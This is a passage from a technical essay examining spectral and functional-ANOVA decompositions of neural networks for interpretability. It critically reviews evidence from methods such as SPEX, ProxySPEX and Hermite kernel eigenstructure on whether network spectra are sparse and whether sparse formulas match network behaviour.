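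Applied to the table, the filter rejects $x_3$ and $x_4$ once a subset contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, and rejects $x_4$ once a subset contains $x_3$. It always rejects $x_5$, which overlaps with the constant. Only $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_1x_2$ remain, the terms Reing and colleagues say a reader would expect. The filter removes the spurious five-way interaction, but each remaining term matches $f$ exactly on the data, so the coefficients can't show which one a network uses.

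The filter also handles inputs that never vary. In one test, Reing and colleagues added constant inputs to a known function of four bits and compared each method's importance scores with the true ones. Activation Spectroscopy had no error, while eight attribution methods had errors of 0.17 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison suits Activation Spectroscopy because Reing and colleagues defined the true importance of a bit as a sum of squared coefficients.

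### Decomposing a function without choosing an order

Another approach is to require less than full orthogonality. The generalised Hoeffding decomposition, also known as functional ANOVA, writes the network as a sum with one component for each subset of inputs:

$$f(x)=\sum_S f_S(x_S),$$

where $x_S$ stands for the inputs in $S$. The components must satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, which means that $f_S$ has inner product 0 under μ with every function that uses only some of the inputs in $S$. The component for a pair therefore contains nothing that a function of either input alone could capture. If the inputs are independent, all the components are orthogonal to one another. If they are dependent, the components for $x_1$ and $x_2$ may still overlap, because neither subset contains the other.

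For bits, Ferrere and colleagues construct the components from scaled parities:

$$\psi_S(x)=\frac{\chi_S(x)}{2^{|S|}\,p_S(x_S)}.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of bits in $S$, and $p_S(x_S)$ is the probability that those bits take the values they have in $x$. When we average $\psi_S$ times a function $g$ of fewer bits, the probability cancels. This leaves a plain average of $\chi_S\,g$ over all settings of the bits in $S$, which is 0 because at least one of those bits has no effect on $g$. If the bits are fair, independent coins, $p_S$ is $2^{-|S|}$, so the scaled parities equal the ordinary ones.

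In the two-bit example, $\psi_1=x_1$ and $\psi_2=x_2$, while $\psi_{12}$ is about 0.53 when the bits agree and −10 when they disagree. The inner products of $1,\psi_1,\psi_2,\psi_{12}$ with one another form the Gram matrix

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0.9&0\\0&0.9&1&0\\0&0&0&5.26\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the basis were orthonormal, $G$ would be the identity matrix, and each coefficient would be the average of $f$ times the corresponding basis function. Here we must instead solve $Gc=m$, where $m$ lists those averages. For $f=x_1$, $m$ is (0, 1, 0.9, 0), which includes the misleading 0.9 from before, but the solution $c$ is (0, 1, 0, 0). This method puts all the weight on $x_1$ without requiring us to choose an order, so it is better than Gram–Schmidt for finding which inputs a function depends on.

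When inputs are correlated, the variances of a function's components no longer add up to the variance of the function. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, then $f=x_1-x_2$ has variance 0.2, because its components $x_1$ and $-x_2$ nearly cancel. Each component has five times the variance of $f$. The sum $x_1+x_2$ has variance 3.8, of which 1.8 comes from the covariance between the components and belongs to neither alone. A statement such as "pairs of inputs account for 12% of the variance" therefore loses its exact meaning.

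The rule for shortening the expansion also fails. Dropping $-x_2$ from $x_1-x_2$ leaves $x_1$, whose mean-square error is 1, five times the error of always guessing 0. The best approximation that uses only $x_1$ is $0.1x_1$. When inputs are correlated, the best weight for a term depends on which other terms the analyst keeps.

The computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With twenty bits, the Gram matrix already has about a trillion entries. Ferrere and colleagues therefore keep only the terms for single inputs, or for single inputs and pairs, and fit the coefficients by least squares with a penalty on large values. They fitted these expansions to small neural networks on four datasets. With pairs included, the expansion reproduced 93% of the variance of a network with 13 binary inputs, 79% with 40 inputs, and 66% with 80. With single inputs only, it reproduced 72% of the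 variance of a network with 233 inputs. These figures are for the full dataset, not held-out inputs. They are meaningful even though the terms overlap, because the total error of a fit is well defined even when its division among the terms is not.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, extend the construction to real-valued inputs. They replace the parities with products of Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal under a uniform distribution on an interval, and divide by the probability density of the inputs involved. They prove that these functions form a Riesz basis. This means that every function of finite mean square has exactly one expansion, and that a two-sided bound takes the place of Parseval's identity:

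$$C_{\min}\sum_i a_i^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_i a_i\xi_i\Big)^2\Big]\;\le\;C_{\max}\sum_i a_i^2,$$

where the $\xi_i$ are the basis functions and the $a_i$ their coefficients. For the single-bit terms in the two-bit example, the constants are 0.1 and 1.9, and $x_1-x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ attain them. As the correlation approaches 1, the lower constant falls to 0, and large coefficients can describe a function with almost no energy.

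The theorem assumes that the inputs lie in a box and that their density lies between two positive constants everywhere in it. This can be reasonable when the input consists of a few measurements, but it fails badly for photographs, because nearly every point in the box of possible pixel values is noise that no camera would produce.

Some applied work avoids pixels by decomposing a network's later stages. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, explain image classifiers through scores for concepts such as "beak". These scores are often correlated, so a linear model can use irrelevant concepts to compensate for errors in how it handles the relevant ones. Their method fits a non-linear model, decomposes it, and keeps the components whose variance exceeds a set fraction of the total variance. But when inputs are correlated,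 the component variances need not sum to the total, as $x_1-x_2$ shows, so a component's fraction may not be its share of the total. They then retrain the model on the selected concepts, which helps because the final weights do not come from the earlier decomposition. They call the assumption of a positive density mild, and it is easier to accept for a handful of scores than for thousands of pixels.

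### When some combinations never occur

If some combinations of inputs have probability 0, the decomposition is not even unique. Suppose a colour can be red, green or blue, and let the bits $r$, $g$ and $b$ be 1 for the colour that is present and 0 for the others. Since exactly one bit is on, $r=1-g-b$. A network that outputs $r$ can therefore be described as depending on the red bit alone or on the other two bits. More data can't show which description is right, because the two formulas agree on every input that can occur.

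The 2025 work by Ferrere and colleagues handles such cases by adding a penalty to the least-squares fit, and they acknowledge that no known rule singles out a best decomposition. The penalty then affects the explanation. A small penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients, leaving the constant free, picks $r$ alone. A small penalty on their squares picks

$$\tfrac13+\tfrac23r-\tfrac13g-\tfrac13b,$$

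which has three terms and the same values. Ferrere and colleagues recommend a mixture of the two penalties, partly because the first can be unstable when many functions nearly coincide. This is sensible statistics, but the number of important terms in the result partly reflects the penalty.

One-hot codes can also produce meaningless interactions. When red, green and blue each get a ±1 bit, every colour has one +1 and two −1s, so the product of the red and green bits always equals the blue bit. An analyst might report an interaction between red and green when the network only detects blue. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, call these fictitious interactions and avoid them by treating colour as a single variable with three values. They give an explicit family of functions that satisfies hierarchical orthogonality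 and can express any function of categorical inputs, whatever the dependence among the inputs.

That removes the false interactions within one category but not the ambiguity between categories. If a table lists both a customer's city and country, the city fixes the country, so a rule that depends on the country can be written as a component of either variable. Both components involve a single variable, so neither hierarchical orthogonality nor a preference for low degree determines which one to use. Ferrere and colleagues prove that the expansion is unique if every combination of values occurs. If only $r$ distinct inputs occur, they show that some $r$ of their functions are enough to express every function on those inputs, but the choice of those functions is not unique.

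They also estimate that ordinary computers can solve exactly for all the terms only up to about 10,000 combinations, or roughly thirteen bits. For larger problems they rely on the relatively few inputs that occur in the data. For example, they decomposed a network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 black-or-white pixels each. For an image of an 8, the strokes on the left that close its loops counted against the label 3, as they should. But with 60,000 inputs and $2^{784}$ possible pixel patterns, many other decompositions fit the same outputs equally well, so this sensible result does not show that the decomposition is correct.

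### Kernel eigenfunctions as a basis for real data

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, give the best reason to think that correlated data may still have a usable orthonormal basis. Their work concerns kernel regression, a method that predicts the output for a new input by comparing it with the training inputs. The comparison uses a kernel $K(x,x')$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Every suitable kernel has eigenfunctions, which satisfy

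$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu}[K(x,x')\,\varphi(x')]=\lambda\,\varphi(x)$$

for some number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. They form an orthonormal basis under μ whether or not the inputs are independent. They also come with an order, because kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues.

Normally these functions are hard to read, since finding them means running a large numerical computation on the data. Karkada and colleagues propose that they are close to a simple formula, which they call the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. First rotate the data to their principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary most, second most, and so on. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance along direction $i$, and let $z_i$ be the coordinate in that direction, rescaled to variance 1. Then for each list of degrees $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\dots$ there is approximately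 one eigenfunction and eigenvalue:

$$\varphi_\alpha=\prod_i h_{\alpha_i}(z_i),\qquad \lambda_\alpha=c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i}.$$

The $h$'s are the Hermite polynomials, and the number $c_{|\alpha|}$ depends only on the kernel and the total degree. The formula applies to rotation-invariant kernels, where rotating both inputs in the same way doesn't change their similarity.

With Gaussian data, the $z_i$ are independent, so these products are exactly orthonormal. If the kernel is wide, meaning its similarity falls off slowly compared with the spread of the data, its constant part is much larger than its linear part, which is much larger than its quadratic part, and so on. Because of this ordering, finding the eigenfunctions amounts to running Gram–Schmidt from low degree to high. Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases of this kind.

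How early a function is learned depends on the direction it varies along as well as its degree. Suppose each extra degree multiplies the eigenvalue by 0.1 along the first direction and by 0.005 along the second. The quadratic function of $z_1$ then has a relative eigenvalue of 0.01, twice that of the linear function of $z_2$, so kernel regression would learn the quadratic one first.

The formula works surprisingly well on real images, even though they are not Gaussian. Karkada and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images resembling a standard set of small photographs), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, using a different kernel for each. The predicted eigenvalues were close to the measured ones over several polynomial degrees. They also used the covariance of the data and a Hermite expansion of the labels to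 predict how the error of kernel regression falls as the training set grows, on tasks such as separating vehicles from animals.

Karkada and colleagues tested the eigenfunctions less strictly than the eigenvalues. They grouped functions with similar eigenvalues and measured the overlap between groups, because a computer can return almost any mixture of eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are nearly equal. Agreement between groups is enough to predict learning curves, but it does not guarantee that any single Hermite polynomial is an eigenfunction. An interpretation that names individual terms would need that guarantee.

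They report three conditions under which the formula breaks down:

- The kernel is too narrow for the spread of the data.
- The variance lies in too few directions. This affects kernels with a sharp peak, such as the Laplace kernel, for which an effective dimension of about 20 is usually enough. The smoother Gaussian kernel does not need this.
- The data are not close enough to Gaussian. Agreement worsened from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, then to handwritten digits, and then to a table of mushroom features.

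The two correlated bits show what can go wrong in the last case. Their principal components are proportional to $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, which are uncorrelated but far from independent, since one is 0 whenever the other is not. The product $h_1(z_1)h_1(z_2)$, which should have mean square 1, is 0 on every input. Data made of bits and one-hot codes are therefore the least suitable for this approach. Karkada and colleagues list no text datasets. They also say they have no precise measure of when data are Gaussian enough, so an analyst can't check the condition in advance.

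The predictions also depend on how the data are prepared. For SVHN and ImageNet, Karkada and colleagues partly equalised the variances of the principal components and rescaled every image to the same length. In one comparison with the Laplace kernel and real labels, the predictions failed without the rescaling.

Even where the formula held, averaging the product of the labels and each Hermite polynomial gave poor coefficients. Small departures from Gaussian data made the polynomials overlap, and the averages then overstated the energy of the overlapping terms. The errors tended to cancel when the target spread its energy over many terms. Real labels often concentrate much of their energy in a few early terms, and for these labels the predicted learning curves were often far off. This is a problem for interpretation because analysts hope to find a few large coefficients. Karkada and colleagues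 corrected the errors by applying Gram–Schmidt to 30,000 polynomials, evaluated on 80,000 samples, in order of increasing degree. The resulting coefficients depend on this order, although starting with the simplest functions is easier to defend than starting with an arbitrary pixel.

### From kernels to trained networks

In theory, a very wide network with suitably scaled weights behaves during training like kernel regression with a fixed kernel. For a fully connected network, that kernel is rotation-invariant. Because the kernel is fixed before training begins, its eigenfunctions depend on the architecture and the inputs, not on the labels. Suppose two such networks with the same architecture are trained on the same photographs, one to recognise animals and the other to judge whether the picture was taken indoors. They would have the same eigenfunctions, so the eigenfunctions can't distinguish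 one network's features from the other's. Ordinary networks, however, do change their internal features during training, which is one reason people want to interpret them. Convolutional networks also differ from this case, because they treat neighbouring pixels specially and so their kernels are not rotation-invariant.

Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer, feature-learning networks on Gaussian data and on CIFAR-5m, each with a single Hermite polynomial as its target, and recorded how long each took to reach a mean-square error of 0.1. The time was roughly proportional to $\lambda_\alpha^{-1/2}$, so the kernel eigenvalue $\lambda_\alpha$ predicted which polynomials the networks would learn fastest. This is good evidence that the basis matters for learning even outside kernel regression. It is much weaker evidence about what the trained networks contain, because the researchers chose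 the polynomials as targets and measured only the training time. A network can learn to output $z_1z_2$ by adding up many hidden units that each respond to some other combination of pixels, and we could not tell from its training time whether any unit computes $z_1$, $z_2$ or their product.

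## How spread out the spectra of trained networks are

The second premise is that, given an input distribution and an orthonormal basis for it, a few coefficients contain most of the energy. The best experiments on language models support something close to this, but they decompose how a network's response to a single input changes as parts of that input are hidden, which is a different function from the network as a whole. There is much less evidence about whole networks.

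### Sparse, low-degree and slowly decaying spectra

A spectrum is sparse if a few coefficients, of any degree, carry nearly all the energy. It is low-degree if nearly all the energy lies in terms with few inputs, however many such terms there are. It decays slowly if the squared coefficients, sorted from largest to smallest, shrink so gradually that each further slice of the energy takes many more terms than the last. A low-degree spectrum can also decay slowly, and then a short list of coefficients misses much of the energy.

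One measure of spread is the effective number of coefficients,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i c_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i c_i^4},$$

where the sums leave out the constant term. If $N$ coefficients are equal and the rest are zero, the numerator is $N^2c^4$ and the denominator is $Nc^4$, so $N_{\text{eff}}=N$. For the parity of twenty bits, it is 1 under fair coin flips and about 230,000 when every bit has mean 0.8.

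Fourth powers give the most weight to the largest coefficients, so this measure can hide a long tail. Suppose one coefficient has half the energy and a million equal coefficients share the other half. The effective number is about 4, but reaching 90% of the energy takes about 800,000 coefficients. It therefore helps to know both the effective number and how many coefficients a given share of the energy requires.

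### The majority vote of 101 bits

The majority vote of 101 fair ±1 bits is about as simple as a rule can be, but its spectrum is not sparse. Only terms of odd degree appear:

| Degree | Number of coefficients | Size of each | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.0796 | 64.0% |
| 3 | 166,650 | 0.0008 | 10.8% |
| 5 | 79,208,745 | 0.000025 | 4.9% |
| 7 and above | about $1.3\times10^{30}$ | varies | 20.4% |

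As the first row shows, 101 coefficients are enough for nearly two thirds of the energy, but reaching 80% takes about 70 million, even if we choose the largest first. (The product of all 101 bits has one of the largest coefficients, the same size as that of a single bit.) The effective number is about 244, which does not reflect the tail.

Most of the energy is at low degree, but the energy above degree $k$ falls slowly as $k$ grows. For a majority vote of very many bits, it is roughly $0.5/\sqrt{k}$, so an analyst who keeps only the terms up to degree $k$ has to quadruple $k$ to halve the energy left out.

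The tail comes from the sharp cut-off between winning and losing. If the output were the sum of the 101 bits instead of the winner, the spectrum would have 101 equal coefficients of degree one and no others. A network that adds up evidence and then makes a decision from the total therefore has a simple spectrum before the decision and a spread-out one after it. Most of the studies below decompose the network's score before the final decision, so they measure the simpler spectrum.

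### The bias towards low frequencies and low degrees

Networks favour slowly varying functions. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that deep networks of rectified linear units learn the slowly varying parts of a target before the rapidly varying ones. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, studied very wide networks with fair-coin inputs, where a parity's degree plays the role of frequency. These networks usually favoured low-degree parities, but the preference could nearly vanish in deep networks with large weights and certain activation functions.

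Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2022), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found the same bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also found that changes which improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the frequency of the learned function overall, while lowering it near the examples of each class. More accurate networks therefore don't necessarily have simpler spectra.

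More recent work makes the link between stability and degree exact for binary inputs. Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), in *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, use a quantity called noise sensitivity. Take a random input, flip each bit with probability $\nu$, and ask how often the ±1 output changes. Flipping multiplies the average contribution of a parity of degree $|S|$ by $(1-2\nu)^{|S|}$, so

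$$\mathrm{NS}_\nu(f)=\tfrac12\sum_S\big(1-(1-2\nu)^{|S|}\big)\,c_S^2.$$

For a term of degree $1/\nu$ or more, $(1-2\nu)^{|S|}$ is at most $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, so the term adds at least 43% of its own energy to the noise sensitivity. The combined energy of these terms is therefore at most three times the noise sensitivity. For example, if flipping 5% of the bits changes 2% of the decisions, at most 6% of the energy lies above degree 20.

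Araya and colleagues apply this to spiking networks, whose units send on-or-off pulses over several time steps. They prove that in wide networks with random weights, flipping up to about $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ input bits usually doesn't change the decision, so most of the energy is below a degree of about $\sqrt n$. The proof doesn't cover training, but in their experiments training tended to make the networks even more stable.

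A short description requires the spectrum to be sparse as well as concentrated at low degree, and the spectral-bias results support only the concentration at low degree. With 1,000 input bits, there are about $3\times10^{41}$ parities of degree 20 or less, and a bound on noise sensitivity doesn't determine whether the energy lies in ten of them or in all of them.

### Spectra of one input with parts hidden

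The strongest evidence for sparsity comes from *SPEX* (February 2025), which avoids the problem of correlated inputs by taking one text of $n$ words and hiding each word independently with probability one half. The resulting distribution over partly hidden texts is called the masking distribution. Under it, the network's output is a function of $n$ fair coin flips, so the parities of these flips form an exact orthonormal basis, however strongly the words depend on one another in ordinary text.

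*SPEX* covers three tasks. DistilBERT, a small language model adapted to judge sentiment, scored 160 film reviews. A three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 from DROP, which require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. The function studied was the model's score for the review being positive in the first task, and a measure of how likely the model was to give its original answer in the other two. The parts of the input hidden from the model were words, except in HotpotQA, where they were sentences.

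A text of 300 words has $2^{300}$ coefficients, so the method must find the large ones without listing them all. It sorts the coefficients into 256 buckets and queries the network on a structured set of masks to get the total in each bucket. If the spectrum is sparse, most buckets contain at most one large coefficient. The method then repeats the queries with selected parts of every mask flipped. Each flip reverses the signs of some coefficients and not others, depending on which words are in each coefficient's subset. The flips follow an error-correcting code, so the pattern of signs identifies the subset even with some interference from small coefficients. The method subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches again, using three different sortings in all. This takes 16,000 to 43,000 queries per text.

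The test is how well the recovered coefficients predict the output on 10,000 fresh random masks. The table gives the average $R^2$, together with the $R^2$ of the best fits using all terms up to a given degree. Such a fit is the parity expansion cut off at that degree. Apart from estimation error, the middle columns therefore show how the energy builds up with degree:

| Task and length | Degree 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | *SPEX* | Coefficients it found |
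|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 | 73 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 | 77 |
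| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | – | – | 0.55 | 36 |

(A dash means that there were too many terms to fit.)

For short reviews the spectrum is low-degree, with single words accounting for 84% of the variance and words and pairs together for 96%. It is not especially sparse, because the 370 coefficients are on average 37% of all the coefficients that such short texts have. For short HotpotQA inputs, single sentences account for only 38% of the variance and four-way interactions still add seven percentage points, which makes sense for questions that need several facts at once.

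The long reviews give the strongest evidence for sparsity. For these reviews, 82 coefficients predict the score better than a linear model with a separate weight for each of more than a thousand words. The coefficients can also be meaningful. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

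We can also turn these figures into a limit on the effective number. If $K$ coefficients hold a share $R^2$ of the variance, the sum of their fourth powers is smallest when they are all equal, which gives

$$N_{\text{eff}}\le\frac{K}{(R^2)^2}.$$

For the longest reviews this is $82/0.71^2$, or about 160, so a modest number of coefficients does dominate. The figure is rough because both inputs are averages over reviews.

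But the majority vote has a similar profile, with 101 single-bit coefficients holding 64% of the energy and an effective number of 244. An $R^2$ of 0.71 from 82 coefficients is compatible with either a hundred more coefficients of moderate size or a tail of many millions. The method can't distinguish these cases because its usual settings look for subsets of about five inputs or fewer and for at most a few hundred coefficients. Anything of high degree, or too diffuse to stand out in a bucket, appears only as unexplained variance. *SPEX* acknowledges that the algorithm can fail when there is no underlying sparsity. On DROP, 33% to 52% of the variance remained unexplained, depending on text length.

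### Two hundred coefficients and nested interactions

*ProxySPEX* reaches a similar $R^2$ with about a tenth of the queries. It trains gradient-boosted trees (a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) to predict the network's output from the mask. The method then computes each tree's exact parity expansion from its branches, adds up the expansions, and keeps the largest coefficients. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, and on captioned photographs with 60 to 85 words and image patches, about 200 coefficients predicted the network as well as the full expansion of the trees.

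This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a short explanation, but it shows that 200 coefficients capture almost everything the trees learned, rather than almost everything the network computes. Trees of limited depth can't contain high-degree terms, and a few thousand queries don't give them enough information to learn a diffuse tail.

*ProxySPEX* relies on interactions being nested, which the direct subset rate measures. Each of the $k$ largest coefficients belongs to a subset of inputs, and removing any one input gives a smaller subset. The rate is the share of these smaller subsets that are also among the top $k$, averaged over the $k$ original subsets. For example, if {1, 3} and {1} are in the top $k$ but {3} is not, the share for {1, 3} is one half. On 20 samples from the review and photograph tasks, the rate stayed above 80% for every $k$ tested.

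We can learn little about interactions from that figure unless many of the top terms are interactions. A purely additive function scores 100% as long as the constant term is on the list, because the only smaller subset of a single input is the empty one. The researchers also ran the earlier method on each sample until its $R^2$ passed 0.9, so they measured nesting only in spectra that a sparse, low-degree formula had already reproduced well.

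Sparse spectra need not be nested. *ProxySPEX* tests the trees on artificial functions made of ten random five-way parities with none of their subsets. The trees did badly even though each function has only ten coefficients, far fewer than for the reviews, so a poor fit from the trees is not evidence that a spectrum is dense.

Nesting also makes a count of coefficients ambiguous. The AND of five inputs is one rule, but its parity expansion has 32 coefficients of equal size, one for every subset of the inputs. Two hundred nested coefficients might therefore describe two hundred separate effects or about six rules like this one.

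### What the proofs of sparse interactions assume

The papers on both methods cite *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) in support of sparsity. Its theorem is about an expansion in ANDs instead of parities. The AND interaction of a set of inputs is the network's output when only those inputs are visible, minus the interactions of all smaller subsets. The output therefore equals the sum of the interactions of every subset of the visible inputs.

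Ren and colleagues prove that a network has relatively few non-negligible interactions of this kind on a given input if three conditions hold:

- The network has no interactions above some fixed order.
- Its average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible.
- Its confidence does not fall too steeply as more of the input disappears.

The second and third conditions are reasonable for many classifiers. A photograph of a dog with a few patches missing still looks like a dog, and it looks more like one as the patches are restored. These conditions are less reasonable for a question whose answer depends on three sentences together, since hiding any one of them may remove the answer. The first condition assumes there are no high-order interactions, so the theorem isn't independent evidence that they are absent.

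A function that is a sum of a few ANDs may need many more parities. One AND of $d$ inputs becomes $2^d$ parities, and one parity of $d$ inputs becomes $2^d$ ANDs, with coefficients as large as $2^d$. If no interaction involves more than three inputs, translating a list of ANDs makes it at most eight times as long, and the theorem remains useful. With a limit of twenty inputs, the list could become about a million times as long.

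The large coefficients also matter in practice. *SPEX* reports that an earlier algorithm based on the AND expansion failed on real models because the conversion amplified small errors in the output. Parities avoid this problem because they are orthonormal, so the transform preserves the total size of the errors.

### Why a sparse explanation of each input does not make the network sparse

Even if these results held perfectly, and a handful of coefficients explained each text under masking, the spectrum of the whole network could still be very spread out, because different texts could have different handfuls.

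For example, suppose a form has 1,000 yes-or-no answers, coded as ±1, and a field that names one of the questions. A network outputs the answer to the named question, or 0 if either the field or that answer is hidden. If we take one completed form and hide parts of it at random, the output depends only on whether those two parts are both visible. This is the AND of two inputs, so four of the $2^{1001}$ coefficients reproduce it exactly.

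Over all forms, if the answers are independent fair coin flips and the named question is chosen uniformly at random, each answer matters for one form in a thousand, so the terms containing it hold 0.1% of the network's energy. No coefficient can exceed that share, whatever basis we choose for the field, so reaching 90% of the energy takes at least 900 coefficients. An auditor who looked at ten forms would see ten very short explanations and could easily conclude that the network follows a few simple rules.

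The masking distribution also differs from the data distribution. In a 300-word review, a random mask hides about 150 words, and fewer than one mask in a hundred million hides 100 or fewer. Almost all of the 10,000 test masks therefore hide about half the words. DistilBERT saw a placeholder for an unknown word in each gap, which makes these inputs unlike real reviews. The coefficients describe how the network responds to such fragments. They may also describe its response to the original review well, but the $R^2$ hardly tests this, because the complete text corresponds to only one of the $2^{300}$ possible masks.

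*SPEX* notes that its formulas use only around $10^{-100}$ percent of the possible coefficients, but this number mostly reflects the length of the text. For 300 words, even a trillion coefficients would be less than $10^{-75}$ percent of the total. The first five degrees of the 101-bit majority vote contain 79 million coefficients, which make up only about $3\times10^{-21}$ percent of the total and still miss a fifth of the energy. The percentage is informative only when an input is short enough for the method to recover a sizeable part of the spectrum. For the shortest reviews, the percentage was 37%.

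The methods can still explain single decisions despite these objections. Someone who wants to know which words drove the score of one review needs only the spectrum for that review. The objections matter when people cite the same results as evidence that networks in general have sparse spectra.

### Measurements across many inputs

The clearest sparse spectra over a complete set of inputs come from networks trained on modular addition, where researchers can test every pair of numbers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* found only a handful of frequencies, a sparser spectrum than the task requires. The function that is 1 when two numbers add up to a given answer, and 0 otherwise, spreads its energy evenly over all the available frequencies. A network can use far fewer because the right answer only has to score higher than the others. Training did produce a sparse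 spectrum here, but the task has an exact and very regular structure.

Sparsity is harder to judge for networks trained on ordinary tabular data. Ferrere and colleagues fitted expansions to small trained networks, averaging over whole datasets rather than over masks of one example, but these expansions don't settle how sparse the networks are. With 80 binary inputs, an expansion with a constant and a term for each input and each pair of inputs has 3,241 terms, and the $R^2$ of the whole expansion doesn't show how many of them mattered.

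*ProxySPEX* reports another measurement over many inputs, this time with parts of the network as the variables. The researchers switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads (units that move information between words) in three layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and recorded its accuracy on 120 history questions. They repeated this for early, middle and late layers. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for a markedly larger share of the energy in the later layers. This spectrum describes how accuracy changes when heads are switched off, so it doesn't show how the intact network depends on its input.

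Karkada and colleagues come closest to measuring the spectrum of a trained network on real photographs, but they decomposed the labels rather than a network. Their targets were two-way distinctions coded as ±1, such as even versus odd house numbers. Such labels often have much of their energy in a few early terms, which gives the second premise some support. How quickly the remaining energy falls off also matters, as their artificial targets show. These have 30,000 terms, and the mean square of the $i$-th coefficient is proportional to $(i+6)^{-\beta}$. At $\beta=1.5$, the first 19 terms hold about half the energy and the first 500 hold 90%. At $\beta=1.1$, reaching those shares takes roughly 180 and 8,600 terms.

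Karkada and colleagues also point out that finding a target's full expansion from limited samples is exactly as hard as learning the target. They estimate the leading coefficients and treat the remaining energy as noise. This works for predicting how fast a method learns, but not for an auditor who needs to know what the remaining energy consists of. Even a complete spectrum of the labels would differ from the spectrum of a network trained on them, because the network makes errors and its scores are not ±1.

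No one appears to have published a measurement of the effective number of coefficients, or the number needed for 90% of the energy, for a large language model over natural text or a modern image classifier over natural images. This is partly because neither kind of data has a ready-made orthonormal basis. The claim that such networks have sparse spectra under their data distribution is therefore an extrapolation from results on masked inputs and modular addition.

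Under fair coin flips, though, people could measure much more than they have. Draw three independent random inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$, and multiply them bit by bit to get a fourth. If we expand all four outputs in parities, every combination averages to zero except those in which the same parity appears four times, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)f(y)f(z)f(xyz)\big]=\sum_S c_S^4.$$

Once the mean is subtracted from $f$, this gives the effective number without finding any coefficients. For a function with ±1 outputs, a million such draws have a standard error of about 0.001, small enough to detect the value of 0.0041 for the 101-bit majority vote. Repeating the noise-flipping test at several values of $\nu$ shows roughly how the energy divides among low, middle and high degrees, again without finding coefficients. Both tests work on masks as well as on real bits, and neither assumes that the spectrum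 is sparse. On the long film reviews, the noise-flipping test could show whether the missing 29% of the variance lies in pairs and triples that the search overlooked or in terms of much higher degree.

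## Energy explained and agreement with the network's behaviour

The third premise is that if a few coefficients hold nearly all the energy of a network's output, the formula built from them behaves as the network does. A theorem guarantees this for networks that answer yes or no. But most networks compute a score for each possible output and pick the highest. For these networks, a formula can explain more than 99% of the variance and still predict the network's choice no better than a coin toss, even on the most ordinary inputs.

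### The guarantee for yes-or-no outputs

Let $f$ take only the values +1 and −1, and let $g$ be any real-valued approximation with mean-square error $\varepsilon$ under μ. If we use the sign of $g$ as the answer, it disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The proof takes two lines. Wherever the answers differ, $g(x)$ is either 0 or on the opposite side of 0 from $f(x)$, so $(f(x)-g(x))^2\ge1$. Averaging over μ gives

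$$\Pr_\mu[\operatorname{sgn}g\neq f]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[(f-g)^2]=\varepsilon.$$

A ±1 function has energy 1, so for a truncated expansion, $\varepsilon$ is the energy of the omitted coefficients. Coefficients that hold 95% of the energy therefore give the right answer on at least 95% of inputs. O'Donnell gives the proof for fair coin flips, but it doesn't use orthogonality or independence, so it works for any input distribution, provided we measure the error and the disagreement under the same one.

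Learning theorists have relied on this step for decades. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) traces it to a 1989 paper by Linial, Mansour and Nisan, who learned a function by estimating its low-degree coefficients from random examples and taking the sign of the resulting sum. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) bounds the method's two sources of error separately. The omitted coefficients contribute at most $\varepsilon$, and with enough examples the errors in the estimated coefficients contribute at most another $\varepsilon$. The learned function therefore disagrees with the original on at most a $2\varepsilon$ fraction of inputs.

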